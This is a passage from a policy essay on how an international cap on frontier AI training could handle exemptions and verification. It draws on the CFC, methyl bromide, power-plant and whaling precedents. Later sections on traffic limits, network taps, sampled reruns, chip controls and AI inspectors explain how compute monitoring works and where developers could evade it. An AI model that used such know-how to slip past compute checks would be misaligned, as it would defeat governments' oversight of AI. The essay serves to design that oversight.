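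Scarcity would also shift chips toward frontier developers. They would outbid a company that uses its chips to choose advertisements, for example, because the exemption would be worth more to them. Frontier training capacity could therefore grow during the notice period even if total chip sales didn't. Developers could also rent exempt chips from other owners, unless the exemption covered only what each chip was used for before the cutoff.

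If the cutoff depended on installation, owners would also rush to install the millions of chips they already have in storage. A lack of electricity might stop some of them. Korolov (2026) reports in *Data center energy constraints and moratoriums are mounting* that power and other constraints are delaying more projects than moratoriums are. A cutoff based on purchase would protect the stored chips without owners having to rush to install them.

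A chip shortage helps least when governments give long notice, because chip makers can use the time to build more factories. The notes on the draft treaty at If Anyone Builds It recommend tighter restrictions on chipmaking equipment than on chips, which last only a few years. A factory built during a rush could supply chips long after the exempt chips wear out, so governments should stop sales of new chipmaking equipment before they announce any relief for chip owners.

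## Whether exemptions hollowed out earlier agreements

A strict cutoff date controls how much an exemption covers when a limit begins, but the exemption can still grow afterwards or outlast the reason for it. Earlier rules on chemicals, power plants and whaling all exempted some of the activity they restricted. The exemption for asthma inhalers ended after twenty years, but American law still treats old power plants more leniently than new ones after more than fifty years.

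### Asthma inhalers

Developed countries had to stop making CFCs for ordinary uses by the start of 1996, but inhalers still used them to propel medicine into the lungs. The Montreal Protocol's members therefore allowed "essential uses". A use qualified if it had no feasible substitute and was either necessary for health or safety or critical to the functioning of society. The government applying also had to show that existing stocks couldn't meet the need.

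Each application for an exemption was for a set quantity in a particular year. An expert committee reviewed the application, and the treaty's members decided. The amounts come from the UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Summary by year of essential use exemptions*.

| Year | CFCs approved for essential uses (metric tons) |
|---|---|
| 1996 | 13,870 |
| 2000 | 8,367 |
| 2004 | 7,720 |
| 2005 | 3,321 |
| 2009 | 682 |
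| 2010 | 2,488 |
| 2013 | 696 |
| 2015 | 258 |
| 2016 | None |

The increase in 2010 came when developing countries reached their own deadline for giving up CFCs and had to start applying for exemptions. Over the twenty years, members approved exemptions for about 101,000 metric tons, roughly a tenth of what the world used in a single year in the mid-1980s.

Substitutes made it possible to phase out CFC inhalers. According to APCTT's *Complete phase-out of ozone-depleting CFCs*, CFC-free inhalers weren't available for most patients in 1996, but companies developed affordable versions of every inhaled treatment over the next twenty years. Members also pressed governments that were slow to switch. Under a 2003 decision quoted by the UNEP Ozone Secretariat, a developed country would soon get no more CFCs unless it submitted a plan to phase out CFC inhalers for salbutamol, a common asthma drug.

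### Methyl bromide

Methyl bromide is an ozone-destroying gas that farmers inject into soil to kill pests before planting. Developed countries were supposed to give it up in 2005, except for "critical uses". EPA's *Critical Use Exemption Information* defines a use as critical if losing the gas would cause "a significant market disruption" and no technically and economically feasible substitute exists. This test was easier to meet than the one for inhalers, because a grower could qualify on economic grounds alone.

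The procedure was much the same. American growers applied to the EPA, the government submitted a national request, the expert committee advised, and the treaty's members decided.

| Year | US request (share of 1991 baseline) | Approved | Approved, in metric tons (approximate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 39% | 37% | 9,400 |
| 2006 | 35% | 32% | 8,200 |
| 2007 | 29% | 26% | 6,600 |
| 2008 | 23% | 21% | 5,400 |
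| 2009 | 19.5% | 16.7% | 4,300 |
| 2010 | 13.4% | 12.7% | 3,200 |
| 2011 | 9.4% | 8.1% | 2,100 |
| 2012 | 4.6% | 4.0% | 1,000 |
| 2013 | 2.5% | 2.2% | 600 |

The tonnages use a baseline of about 25,500 metric tons, which follows from EPA figures reprinted by SeedQuest (2006).

The United States could therefore use more methyl bromide in the first year of the ban than just before it. American use had already fallen to 30% of the baseline by 2002, according to the campaign group Pesticide Action Network. Its update *U.S. Muscles Montreal Protocol on MB Limits* (2004) complained that the 37% exemption would reverse some of that progress. Part of the 37% had to come from stockpiles, so new production rose by less than permitted use did. Tomato and strawberry fields accounted for more than half of the American uses listed in the UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Annex II*, an early version of the 2005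 approvals.

Members always cut the American request, but by only 5% to 14%. Having to apply again each year probably limited the exemptions more. In a draft decision reproduced in the UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Annex III*, the United States asked for three years of exemptions at once, including 8,425 metric tons for 2007. Members eventually approved about 6,600 for that year, a fifth less.

The approvals from 2005 to 2013 add up to about 18% of what growers would have used over those nine years at the baseline rate. The exemption badly weakened the ban at first, but the exemption kept shrinking, and the United States last requested one for 2016.

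A separate exemption for quarantine has no tonnage limit and no end date. EPA's *Exemptions from the Class I Phaseout* explains that it covers fumigating shipping packages to kill foreign pests. Each government decides which treatments count, without asking the other members. The United States also counts some soil treatment at nurseries required to supply pest-free plants, which looks a lot like the farm use the treaty restricts. Worldwide quarantine use has stayed at roughly 10,000 metric tons a year for about two decades, more than American growers' critical uses at their peak. Countries have good reasons to keep foreign insects out, but nothing in the exemption requires them to switch when a substitute appears.

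### Old power plants under the Clean Air Act

In 1970 the US Congress set pollution standards for new power plants but not for existing ones. It tightened the standards in 1977, so that large new coal boilers effectively needed scrubbers, which remove sulfur dioxide from the exhaust. The EPA later estimated that installing one on a 100-megawatt boiler cost $25 million to $150 million. Lawmakers expected the old plants to close after about 30 years, but *Still your grandfather's boiler* (Bialek, Gregory and colleagues, 2022) reports that more than 40% of the coal boilers running in 1977 were still running in 2018.

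The exemption was partly responsible, because it made an old plant cheaper to keep than to replace. In a 2025 revision of that study, Bialek-Gregory, Gregory and colleagues estimate that the exemption lowered a boiler's chance of retiring in a given year by 2.4 percentage points, or 60%, which implies a drop from 4% to 1.6%. At those rates, 72 of 100 exempt boilers would still be running after twenty years, compared with 44 if none had been exempt. Exempt boilers also ran about 1,150 more hours a year.

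The revision puts the damage from the extra sulfur dioxide at up to $2.5 billion a year. The earlier version estimated $65 billion for 1998, so the dollar cost is much less certain than the effect on retirement.

Older research mostly agrees that the exemption kept plants open, but is less clear about its effect on pollution. *The Effects of Vintage-Differentiated Environmental Regulation* (Stavins, 2005) describes a study that found regulation raised the average age of power plants by more than 22% between 1969 and 1983. The same study mostly found no significant effect of age on emissions. Another study found that companies ran their new plants less and their old plants more because scrubbers were expensive to operate.

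A plant was supposed to lose its exemption if its owner modified it in a way that raised emissions, but routine maintenance didn't count. The difference was hard to define and worth a lot of money. In 1999 the government began suing power companies, alleging that they had passed off major upgrades as maintenance. In 2003 the EPA tried to classify many equipment replacements as routine if they cost no more than 20% of the unit's value, but a court struck down the rule in 2006.

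Companies also disputed how to measure an increase in emissions. *Bringing New Source Review Back* (Rabinowitsh) discusses the case of Duke Energy, which had replaced parts in its old plants so that they could run longer each day. If a plant emits two tons an hour and its owner extends its running time from 5,000 to 7,000 hours a year, its hourly emissions stay the same, but its yearly emissions rise from 10,000 tons to 14,000. Duke wanted the hourly measure, but in 2007 the Supreme Court held that the EPA could use the yearly one.

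*Enforcement of vintage differentiated regulations* (Bushnell and Wolfram, 2012) found that strict enforcement led owners to invest less in plants that might lose their exemption, with no discernible effect on emissions. *Grandfathering and Environmental Regulation* (Nash and Revesz, 2007) argues that looser rules wouldn't solve the problem, because letting owners modernize freely encourages some useful upgrades but removes the pressure to make others. An expiry date would have avoided much of this dispute, because owners would eventually have had to comply whether they upgraded or not.

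William Bumpers, a lawyer who represents owners of coal plants, defends the exemption in the debate *Grandfathering Coal* (Revesz, Bumpers and colleagues, 2016). He says it would have been politically impossible to require controls on every major source of pollution in 1970. States were also supposed to regulate old plants where the air was too dirty. Jack Lienke, a critic of the exemption, answers that many states didn't enforce their limits, and that courts gave plants new deadlines when they missed the old ones. He also notes that Congress put controls on existing sources of water pollution in 1972, though they were milder than those for new sources. The water law is good evidence that Congress could have asked for more, but it doesn't show that the power industry would have accepted it.

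### Whaling for research

The 1946 whaling treaty lets any member government issue permits to kill whales "for purposes of scientific research", in whatever numbers it thinks fit. This mattered little while commercial whaling was legal. In 1982 the International Whaling Commission (IWC), which runs the treaty, voted for a moratorium on commercial whaling, starting with the 1985–86 season. Japan objected, which exempted it. According to Statista's *Whaling no end in sight*, Japan withdrew its objection after the United States threatened to exclude it from American fishing grounds. Japan then began issuing research permits.

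Japan's research catches grew from 273 whales in the 1987–88 season to 1,243 in 2005, counting the Antarctic season that began that year. The IWC's table *Total catches since 1986* shows that Japan killed 2,769 whales in 1986, so research whaling at its peak was 45% as large as the earlier commercial hunt. In total, Japan killed about 17,600 whales under research permits, and the treaty allowed it to sell the meat.

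The IWC's scientific committee reviewed Japan's plans but could only advise. The Australian Antarctic Division's *The laws of whaling* says the government issuing a permit made the final decision. In 2010 Australia took Japan to the International Court of Justice over its Antarctic whaling program.

The judges asked whether the program's design was reasonable for its stated aims, without trying to define good science, and found by 12 votes to 4 that it wasn't. According to the court's summary, *Whaling in the Antarctic (Australia v. Japan)* (2014), the plan called for killing about 850 minke whales, 50 fin whales and 50 humpbacks a year. Japan had killed only 103 minke whales in the 2012–13 season, 18 fin whales in seven seasons, and no humpbacks, yet it never revised its targets. The program had killed about 3,600 minke whales and produced two peer-reviewed papers, neither of which addressed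 its objectives.

The court objected that the program's catches didn't match its plan and ordered Japan to revoke the permits. Japan killed no whales in the Antarctic the following season, then started a new program with a target of 333 minke whales a year. It met that target in each of the next four seasons, killing between 333 and 335 whales a season, more than in any of the four seasons before the judgment.

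Japan kept trying to get the moratorium lifted. The IWC rejected its last proposal by 41 votes to 27 in September 2018 (TerraDaily 2018, *Japan to resume commercial whaling after IWC withdrawal*). Japan left the treaty in June 2019 and resumed commercial whaling the next day, but only in its own waters. Its quota for the rest of that year was 227 whales (Fobar 2018, *Japan will resume commercial whaling. Get the facts*), compared with 640 killed under research permits in 2018. Some experts thought leaving would save Japan the expense of its Antarctic hunts (Sieg and Takenaka 2018, *Japan to resume commercial whaling after pulling out of IWC*).

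The moratorium has survived without Japan. Kessler (2026), in *International Whaling Commission rejects push to revive commercial whaling*, reports that supporters of commercial whaling again failed to revive it at the IWC's latest meeting. The research exemption may have helped keep Japan in the treaty for three decades. Without it, Japan might have left sooner, or kept its objection and hunted openly, as Norway did.

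### Why some exemptions shrank

| Exemption | Yearly cap | End date | Who had to prove their case | Who decided | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CFCs for inhalers | Yes | Approvals ran out unless renewed | The applicant | Treaty members, advised by experts | Ended after 2015 |
| Methyl bromide on American crops | Yes | Approvals ran out unless renewed | The applicant | Treaty members, advised by experts | Fell from 37% of baseline to 2.2% in eight years |
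| Methyl bromide for quarantine | No | None | The user, to its own government | Each government | Continues |
| Old American power plants | None at first | None | The regulator, in disputes over modifications | The EPA and the courts | Over 40% of 1977's coal boilers still ran in 2018 |
| Japanese research whaling | Set by Japan | None | Countries that objected | Japan, until the court ruled | Yearly catches more than quadrupled by 2005 |

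Five cases are too few to show how much each rule contributed, especially since the two exemptions that shrank had nearly all the same rules. Both also had substitutes, but the power plants give good reason to doubt that substitutes alone explain why the exemptions shrank. Cleaner ways to make electricity existed throughout, but owners of exempt plants had little reason to adopt them. The court likewise found no sign that Japan had studied whether other methods, such as taking small skin samples, could replace some of the killing, even though these methods had improved a lot over twenty years. Substitutes seem to end an exemption only when someone other than the user regularly checks whether the user still needs it.

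The two Montreal Protocol exemptions also show how much the wording of the test matters. The same treaty and much the same procedure produced a narrow exemption for inhalers and a very large one for American farmers, partly because the test for farmers was economic. The same test would be useless for AI, because any developer could show that a ban on frontier training would disrupt its market.

Waiting for an exemption to shrink is also riskier for AI than it was for ozone. In the earlier example, companies would carry out 100 of the prohibited training runs a year if there were no limit. If an exemption shrank at the same rate as the American one for methyl bromide, it would allow 37 runs in the first year and about 160 over nine years. A single run might be enough to cause a catastrophe. Better algorithms would also make each exempt run more dangerous every year, whereas a ton of CFCs did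 roughly the same damage in 2010 as in 1996.

### Science and narrow models

Scientists have a strong case for an exemption, since some biological models already exceed the compute ceiling in MIRI's draft treaty and would need the technical body's approval. Approvals would be safer if they counted against a fixed yearly total of compute and expired unless the scientists applied again. If the total were 4 × 10^25 FLOP, the body could approve 20 runs the size of the DNA model Evo 2. Scientists would then compete for limited compute and would have a reason to object when a company passed off a commercial project as research.

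The whaling judgment suggests how to check for abuse. The technical body could compare the computing a lab asked for with the computing it used and the results it published. A lab that got computing for 50 protein models, trained six and published nothing would have trouble getting more. Governments should also forbid labs from selling general-purpose services based on an exempt model, because selling whale meat gave Japan a reason to keep hunting whether or not the research was useful.

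A narrow model is easier to check than a research program, because inspectors can look at the training data beforehand and test the model afterwards. If a model for reading medical scans can also write software, its developer has broken the terms. But a final test can reveal this only once the model exists, so inspectors should also test it during training and stop the run if it is learning to do other things.

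Developers would also argue about what counts as a new run, as power companies argued about what counted as a modification. A company could train a model with a tenth of the permitted computing, call it finished, and then "update" it twenty times, using the same amount each time. Governments could prevent this by counting all the computing used to train a model and its predecessors, just as the EPA counted emissions over a year rather than an hour.

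### Safety research

Safety research has the strongest claim to an exemption, because most people who want a limit hope that researchers will use the time to make AI safer. It is also very hard to separate from other AI research. For example, researchers developed a method of training models on human ratings partly so that the models would follow people's wishes, and the same method turned language models into popular commercial products.

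*Article VIII*, a draft treaty article on research from If Anyone Builds It, would restrict work that makes frontier models more capable or more efficient, whatever the researcher's motive. An international agency would classify restricted work as "Banned" or "Controlled", and Controlled research could continue under monitoring. This is better than letting each government decide, as the whaling treaty did. But the agency could move the boundary when researchers or companies asked it to, and the article sets no expiry date for permissions. If most of the experts advising the agency worked for AI developers, the boundary would probably move in the developers' favor.

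A safer rule would let researchers study existing models and modify them in small experiments, but not train more capable ones. This would rule out some useful work, since more capable models may fail in ways that no existing model does. If governments wanted to allow such work, they could restrict it to one jointly supervised site, with a fixed amount of computing and a ban on releasing the models.

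### Military systems

A military exemption would be the hardest to police. Governments would want to judge their own needs, as Japan did with whaling, and would have a better excuse than Japan had for refusing to explain them. The EU's AI Act excludes systems used only for military, defense or national security purposes, with no cap and no end date. If a frontier limit did the same, a developer could continue frontier training under a defense contract with the government responsible for stopping it.

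Armed forces have sometimes accepted outside limits. From 1996 to 2001, the Montreal Protocol's members approved about 60 metric tons a year of a banned solvent, which American companies needed to make rocket motors for the Space Shuttle and the Titan, a rocket that launched military satellites. The United States could state the quantity without revealing much about the rockets. But other countries would learn little from a declared amount of computing about what a military model could do, and neither the United States nor China would want the other's inspectors to examine its training data.

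The two governments could instead refuse any military exemption from the training ceiling and let their armed forces use approved models and small, narrow ones. Each would still have to trust that the other had no secret program, but inspectors who found a large military training run could report a violation without judging whether the run was necessary.

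## Whether data centers can be held to permitted work

Redirection and most exemptions work only if inspectors can tell what a data center's chips are doing. Under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, owners would have to switch off any chips that inspectors couldn't check. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements and treats a complete shutdown as the last resort. It argues that reliable checks make an agreement easier to adopt because permitted work can continue. Better checks would also leave owners with more of their income.

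### Why training needs more traffic than inference

A large training run uses thousands of chips. Typically, each group of chips holds its own copy of the model, processes different text and calculates how every parameter should change. The groups must combine their results before the next step, or the copies would diverge. They therefore exchange a number for every parameter at each step, for weeks. Copies of a finished model don't need to exchange anything, because each one serves different customers. They receive requests and send answers as text, which takes up very little space.

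*De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* (Sarbakysh and Moskvin, 2026) estimates how much more traffic training needs than answering requests, using DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model with 671 billion parameters. At two bytes per parameter, each group of chips would send about 1.3 trillion bytes and receive as many at every training step, or about 270 gigabytes (GB) a second in total if a step took 10 seconds. A group of 72 chips answering requests with the same model would need about 1.4 megabytes (MB) a second, so training needs nearly 200,000 times as much traffic.

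A speed limit between the two would allow inference but make large training runs impractical. At 2 MB a second, those 72 chips could still send their answers, but sending the updates for one training step would take almost eight days.

### The test on four chips

Sarbakysh and Moskvin published a test of this idea in July 2026. They used two machines, each with two Nvidia A100 chips, which predate the H100. They trained small models across both machines, then used finished models to produce text, images and video. Training traffic averaged about 1 GB a second in one comparison and 2 to 3 GB a second in others, while text inference averaged about 10 KB a second. They propose a limit of 1 MB a second for this setup.

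They also tried a training method that reduces communication by having the machines work separately and combine their results only every 500 steps. Total traffic fell about a hundredfold, but each exchange still reached 150 to 200 MB a second, and the monitor detected it. Future methods might need much less communication, so governments would have to review the limit regularly.

Some permitted work came close to the limit. Image generation peaked at about 700 kilobytes a second with only one request every two seconds, so a busy image service would need a higher limit. Loading a model onto the chips exceeded the limit, though inspectors could allow occasional transfers of this kind.

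The test was far from realistic. Commercial services use many more chips and larger models, and Sarbakysh and Moskvin didn't test the experiments that take up most research computing. Their monitoring software also ran on the machines it was measuring, so in a real data center the owner would control the evidence. That might be acceptable for a voluntary promise, but not for an agreement between rival governments. The gap between training and inference is large enough to remain despite many of these problems, but the figure of 1 MB a second probably wouldn't hold.

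Traffic limits are also better suited to enforcing high ceilings on training than low ones. A large model needs dozens or even hundreds of chips with fast connections to each other to answer requests, so a limit can slow only the connections outside each group. Scher and Thiergart give the example of a group of 128 chips with fast internal connections and slow external ones. At the speeds used earlier, 128 H100s would take about 25 years to complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP, but only three months for one of 10^24. A traffic limit could therefore enforce a high ceiling almost by itself, but the low one in MIRI's draft would need other checks too.

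### Recording and rerunning the work

Inspectors could also record what enters and leaves each group of chips, then check a sample of it. Naci Cankaya, a researcher at MIRI, sets out a design for this in a working draft, *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*.

1. A device called a network tap copies the traffic on each outside connection and computes a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if any of the data changes.
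2. Inspectors receive the fingerprints. The owner keeps the data and a log of what the chips were doing.
3. Inspectors later choose fingerprints at random, and the owner feeds the matching data into isolated computers inside the data center.
4. Those computers rerun the work and report whether the result matches what the owner declared.

Inspectors would need to rerun only a small part of the work. If a share *p* of the records is false and inspectors check *n* of them at random,

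*chance of finding at least one false record = 1 − (1 − p)^n.*

If 1% of records are false, checking 300 at random gives a 95% chance of finding at least one false record. If 0.1% are false, the same chance requires about 3,000 checks. These numbers are the same whether the data center produces a million records or a billion. But 0.1% of a data center with 100,000 chips is 100 chips, so a low ceiling on computing again requires more checks.

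Exact reruns are difficult because chips round numbers as they add them, so the result depends on the order of addition. The owner would have to record details such as the software version and how many requests the chips processed together. Cankaya has reproduced results exactly for a model with 4 billion parameters, which is far smaller than frontier models.

The two sides would also have to trust the computers that do the rerunning. Scher and Thiergart call for a data center that both sides trust, and admit this is a lot to ask. Cankaya would instead install at least three sets of computers, one trusted by each side and one by a third party, and release a result only when all the sets produced matching results.

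Engineers have built parts of this system but not the whole. Sarbakysh and Moskvin cite prototype taps from two groups, Ulyssean and Amodo. Amodo's *Network Traffic Hashing* examines which parts of the traffic a device should fingerprint. Taps are ordinary equipment, and the Frankfurt stock exchange uses 60 devices to capture its network traffic. It matters where inspectors put them. Cankaya's *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* explains that a tap inside the data center can miss traffic that stays at a lower level of the network. Taps on the outside connections also have far less data to handle than taps inside.

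Cankaya wants the equipment to cost less than 10% as much as the chips it monitors, and ideally less than 1%. For the $1 billion cluster used as an example throughout, that would be under $100 million, and ideally under $10 million. Nobody has yet built a full system to test these targets.

Owners would probably worry more about secrecy. Their data would stay on site, but the isolated computers would handle model parameters and customers' requests, so even a small leak could be serious. Zero-knowledge proofs, which let someone prove a calculation was correct without revealing its inputs, might eventually remove this risk. In one demonstration, proving that a 13-billion-parameter model had processed about 2,000 tokens (word fragments) took 13 minutes on one A100 GPU.

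False alarms could be expensive too. A mismatch might come from cheating, a faulty chip or a software bug. If inspectors checked 1,000 records a day and one in a thousand failed for technical reasons, they'd get about one false alarm a day. The example cluster earns $180 million a year from permitted work, so its owner would lose about $500,000 for each day it was switched off. The agreement should set how many failures justify an investigation, and let the cluster keep running during a routine one.

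### Inspectors and controls inside the chips

Seven of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare include on-site inspectors, while only three include rerunning declared work. Inspectors can count chips, check how they are connected and guard the monitoring equipment. Companies in other industries already accept something similar. For example, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps two resident inspectors at each commercial nuclear power plant. Scher and Thiergart argue that physical access can often make up for technology that isn't ready, but inspectors can't tell what a chip is calculating by looking at it.

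Controls built into the chips could show much more. A chip could log its work, stop working without a license, or shut down on command. But an inspector would have to trust the company that made the chip, and perhaps that company's government. Nuclear arms control researchers have spent three decades trying to build electronics that rival states could both trust, and according to Cankaya they have succeeded only with extremely simple devices. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate of two to five years to develop secure controls for AI chips, and hope that adding them to existing chips would take one or two years. Many of today's chips would be close to retirement by then.

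*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) recommends several independent methods, so that one can catch what another misses. They include technical methods, such as chip controls, taps and sensors that measure things like power use, as well as whistleblower programs, interviews with staff and ordinary intelligence work. The methods that rely on people are the closest to ready, but they depend on how many employees know about a violation and whether those employees are loyal to the company. The paper warns that cheaters will probably be able to get around the technical methods until research makes substantial progress.

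| Method | What inspectors learn | How ready it is | Cost to the owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic limits | How much data moves between groups of chips | Tested on four chips | Little loss of secrecy, but slower model loading and no work that needs fast connections between groups |
| Recording traffic | A fingerprint of everything that enters or leaves | Prototype taps | New equipment and a lot of data storage |
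| Rerunning samples | Whether the owner described the work truthfully | Exact reruns of a small model | Sensitive data enters computers the owner doesn't fully control |
| On-site inspectors | Which chips are present and how they are connected | Routine in other industries | Foreign officials in the building |
| Controls inside chips | Potentially everything the chips do | Years from being secure against a rival state | New or modified chips |

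Baker and colleagues consider only projects that use thousands of chips for several months. A much smaller project could reach the ceiling in MIRI's draft. There is therefore stronger evidence that governments could verify a cap on the very largest runs than that they could verify one as low as MIRI's.

### Where training and inference overlap

Developers now use reinforcement learning to improve a model after its initial training, and much of this process is inference. The model attempts a task many times, a program grades the attempts, and the developer adjusts the parameters to make the successful ones more likely. The adjustments are a small part of the work, so traffic is a poor indicator of whether a data center is training a model. Sarbakysh and Moskvin say that traffic limits may not be effective against reinforcement learning and leave a full analysis for later.

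The definition of training should include the attempts whenever a developer uses them to change a model. MIRI's draft limits further training of existing models to 10^23 FLOP. If the attempts used 90% of the computing and only the adjustments counted toward the limit, a developer could use 10^24 FLOP in total.

Inspectors could also check the model itself. Training changes a model's parameters, so a developer that had only answered requests should still have exactly the model that governments approved. Cankaya considers it straightforward to check whether a model is on an approved list. Scher and Thiergart would combine checks like these with a full account of how the owner used its chips, to show that too little unexplained time remained for a prohibited training run.

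### Scientific work

Simulations are harder than inference to check by monitoring traffic between machines. In a typical weather simulation, each machine calculates one region and must exchange data with the machines handling neighboring regions at every time step. A traffic limit strict enough to stop training could therefore stop the simulation too. Sarbakysh and Moskvin didn't test simulations, so their results don't show where a workable limit would be.

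Simulations should often be easier to rerun than AI workloads, because many scientists publish their code and there are no customers' conversations to protect. Inspectors could take the saved state of a weather simulation, rerun the next simulated hour and compare the results. Military simulations would be an exception.

It would make sense to run simulations in separate facilities, where H100s could keep their fast connections but be limited to 64-bit arithmetic. MIRI's draft already calls for governments to avoid housing AI chips alongside other computers, because mixing them makes inspection harder.

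Training a scientific AI model produces the same kind of network traffic as training any other model. This is manageable for small models, because a group of 128 H100s could train one the size of AlphaFold 2 in under seven hours without fast outside connections. Larger models would need the case-by-case approval discussed earlier.

### When permitted models do AI research

All of these checks assume that approved models can't do much to advance AI research, which Scher and colleagues thought was true in 2025. They wrote that it is much easier to check whether anyone is training a new model than whether an old one is doing dangerous work, and warned that the second check might become impossible as models improved.

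By late 2026 that assumption no longer looked safe. METR, an American nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks studying whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to help from AI (Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). By those estimates, the pace without AI would have been about 1.2 times the old one.

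The estimate is uncertain. Lorica reports that the speedup ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyzed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 times when METR included other companies' models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the best evidence, so outsiders can't check it.

Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold that is met when progress is twice as fast as the fastest pace sustained before AI contributed much to research, and AI is plausibly the cause. Anthropic said in an amended stock market filing on November 10 that it had met this threshold, basing this on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the company's July models had already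 crossed an early warning threshold, though it agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on the review, thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold for doubled progress (*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, 2026).

METR studied models that worked alongside Anthropic's researchers and had large clusters for experiments. A limit would prevent many of those experiments, so permitted models would probably speed up research less than they do now. But even a smaller effect could matter over several years. If AI help also doubled the pace of algorithmic progress, the computing needed for a given level of ability would fall ninefold a year instead of threefold. After one year, developers could do with 10^24 FLOP what takes almost 10^25 today.

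MIRI's draft would ban most of this research whether people or models did it, but enforcement relies on interviewing and watching the few people with the skills to do it. Enforcement gets much harder if one data center can run thousands of copies of a capable model, because inspectors would have to examine what the copies were working on. Cankaya regards the use of approved models for forbidden purposes as the hardest violation to detect.

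### What barring that research would cost owners

Barring AI research alone wouldn't remove much of the owners' income, because AI developers are probably the heaviest users of AI for that research, and the draft would already stop most of it. Owners could lose much more if inspectors couldn't recognize AI research, since code for training a model can look a lot like other code. Governments might then bar a wider range of work to be safe.

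The table applies this to the $1 billion cluster, which would earn $300 million a year without a limit. The shares of income lost are assumptions.

| What governments bar besides training | Permitted income lost | Income left per year | Owner's total loss over three years, valued today |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | None | $180 million | $298 million |
| AI research only | 5% | $171 million | $321 million |
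| All programming | 40% | $108 million | $477 million |
| Any use of the newest models | 50% | $90 million | $522 million |
| All inference | 100% | None | $746 million |

Inspectors could enforce a ban on the newest models fairly easily, because they'd only have to check which model was running. But this ban would cost owners far more than a ban on AI research, and could roughly double the largest cloud companies' losses in the mildest scenario. Downloadable models would also stay in circulation, and Scher and colleagues accept that governments can't stop people from using them.

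A ban that covers only AI research requires a person or a machine to judge what each piece of work is for. Cankaya suggests AI inspectors that read sampled records on the isolated computers and report only a verdict. Researchers have built an early version that is meant to tell training from inference, but judging a customer's purpose is much harder. Nobody has shown that such an inspector could withstand attempts to mislead it. Customers might also object to any system that reads their requests, even if the requests never leave the data center.

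Developers could make the inspectors' job easier by training approved models to refuse work that would break the agreement. Scher and Thiergart thought in 2024 that this was probably feasible for the models of the time after a few years of research, but might be extremely difficult for more capable models. Owners would lose little income if models refused only prohibited work, but a model that refused too much ordinary programming would lose customers.

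Owners would have a financial reason to support better inspection. In the table, recognizing AI research accurately instead of barring all programming saves the owner $156 million. Even if the monitoring equipment cost $100 million, 10% of the cluster's cost, the owner would be better off paying for it.
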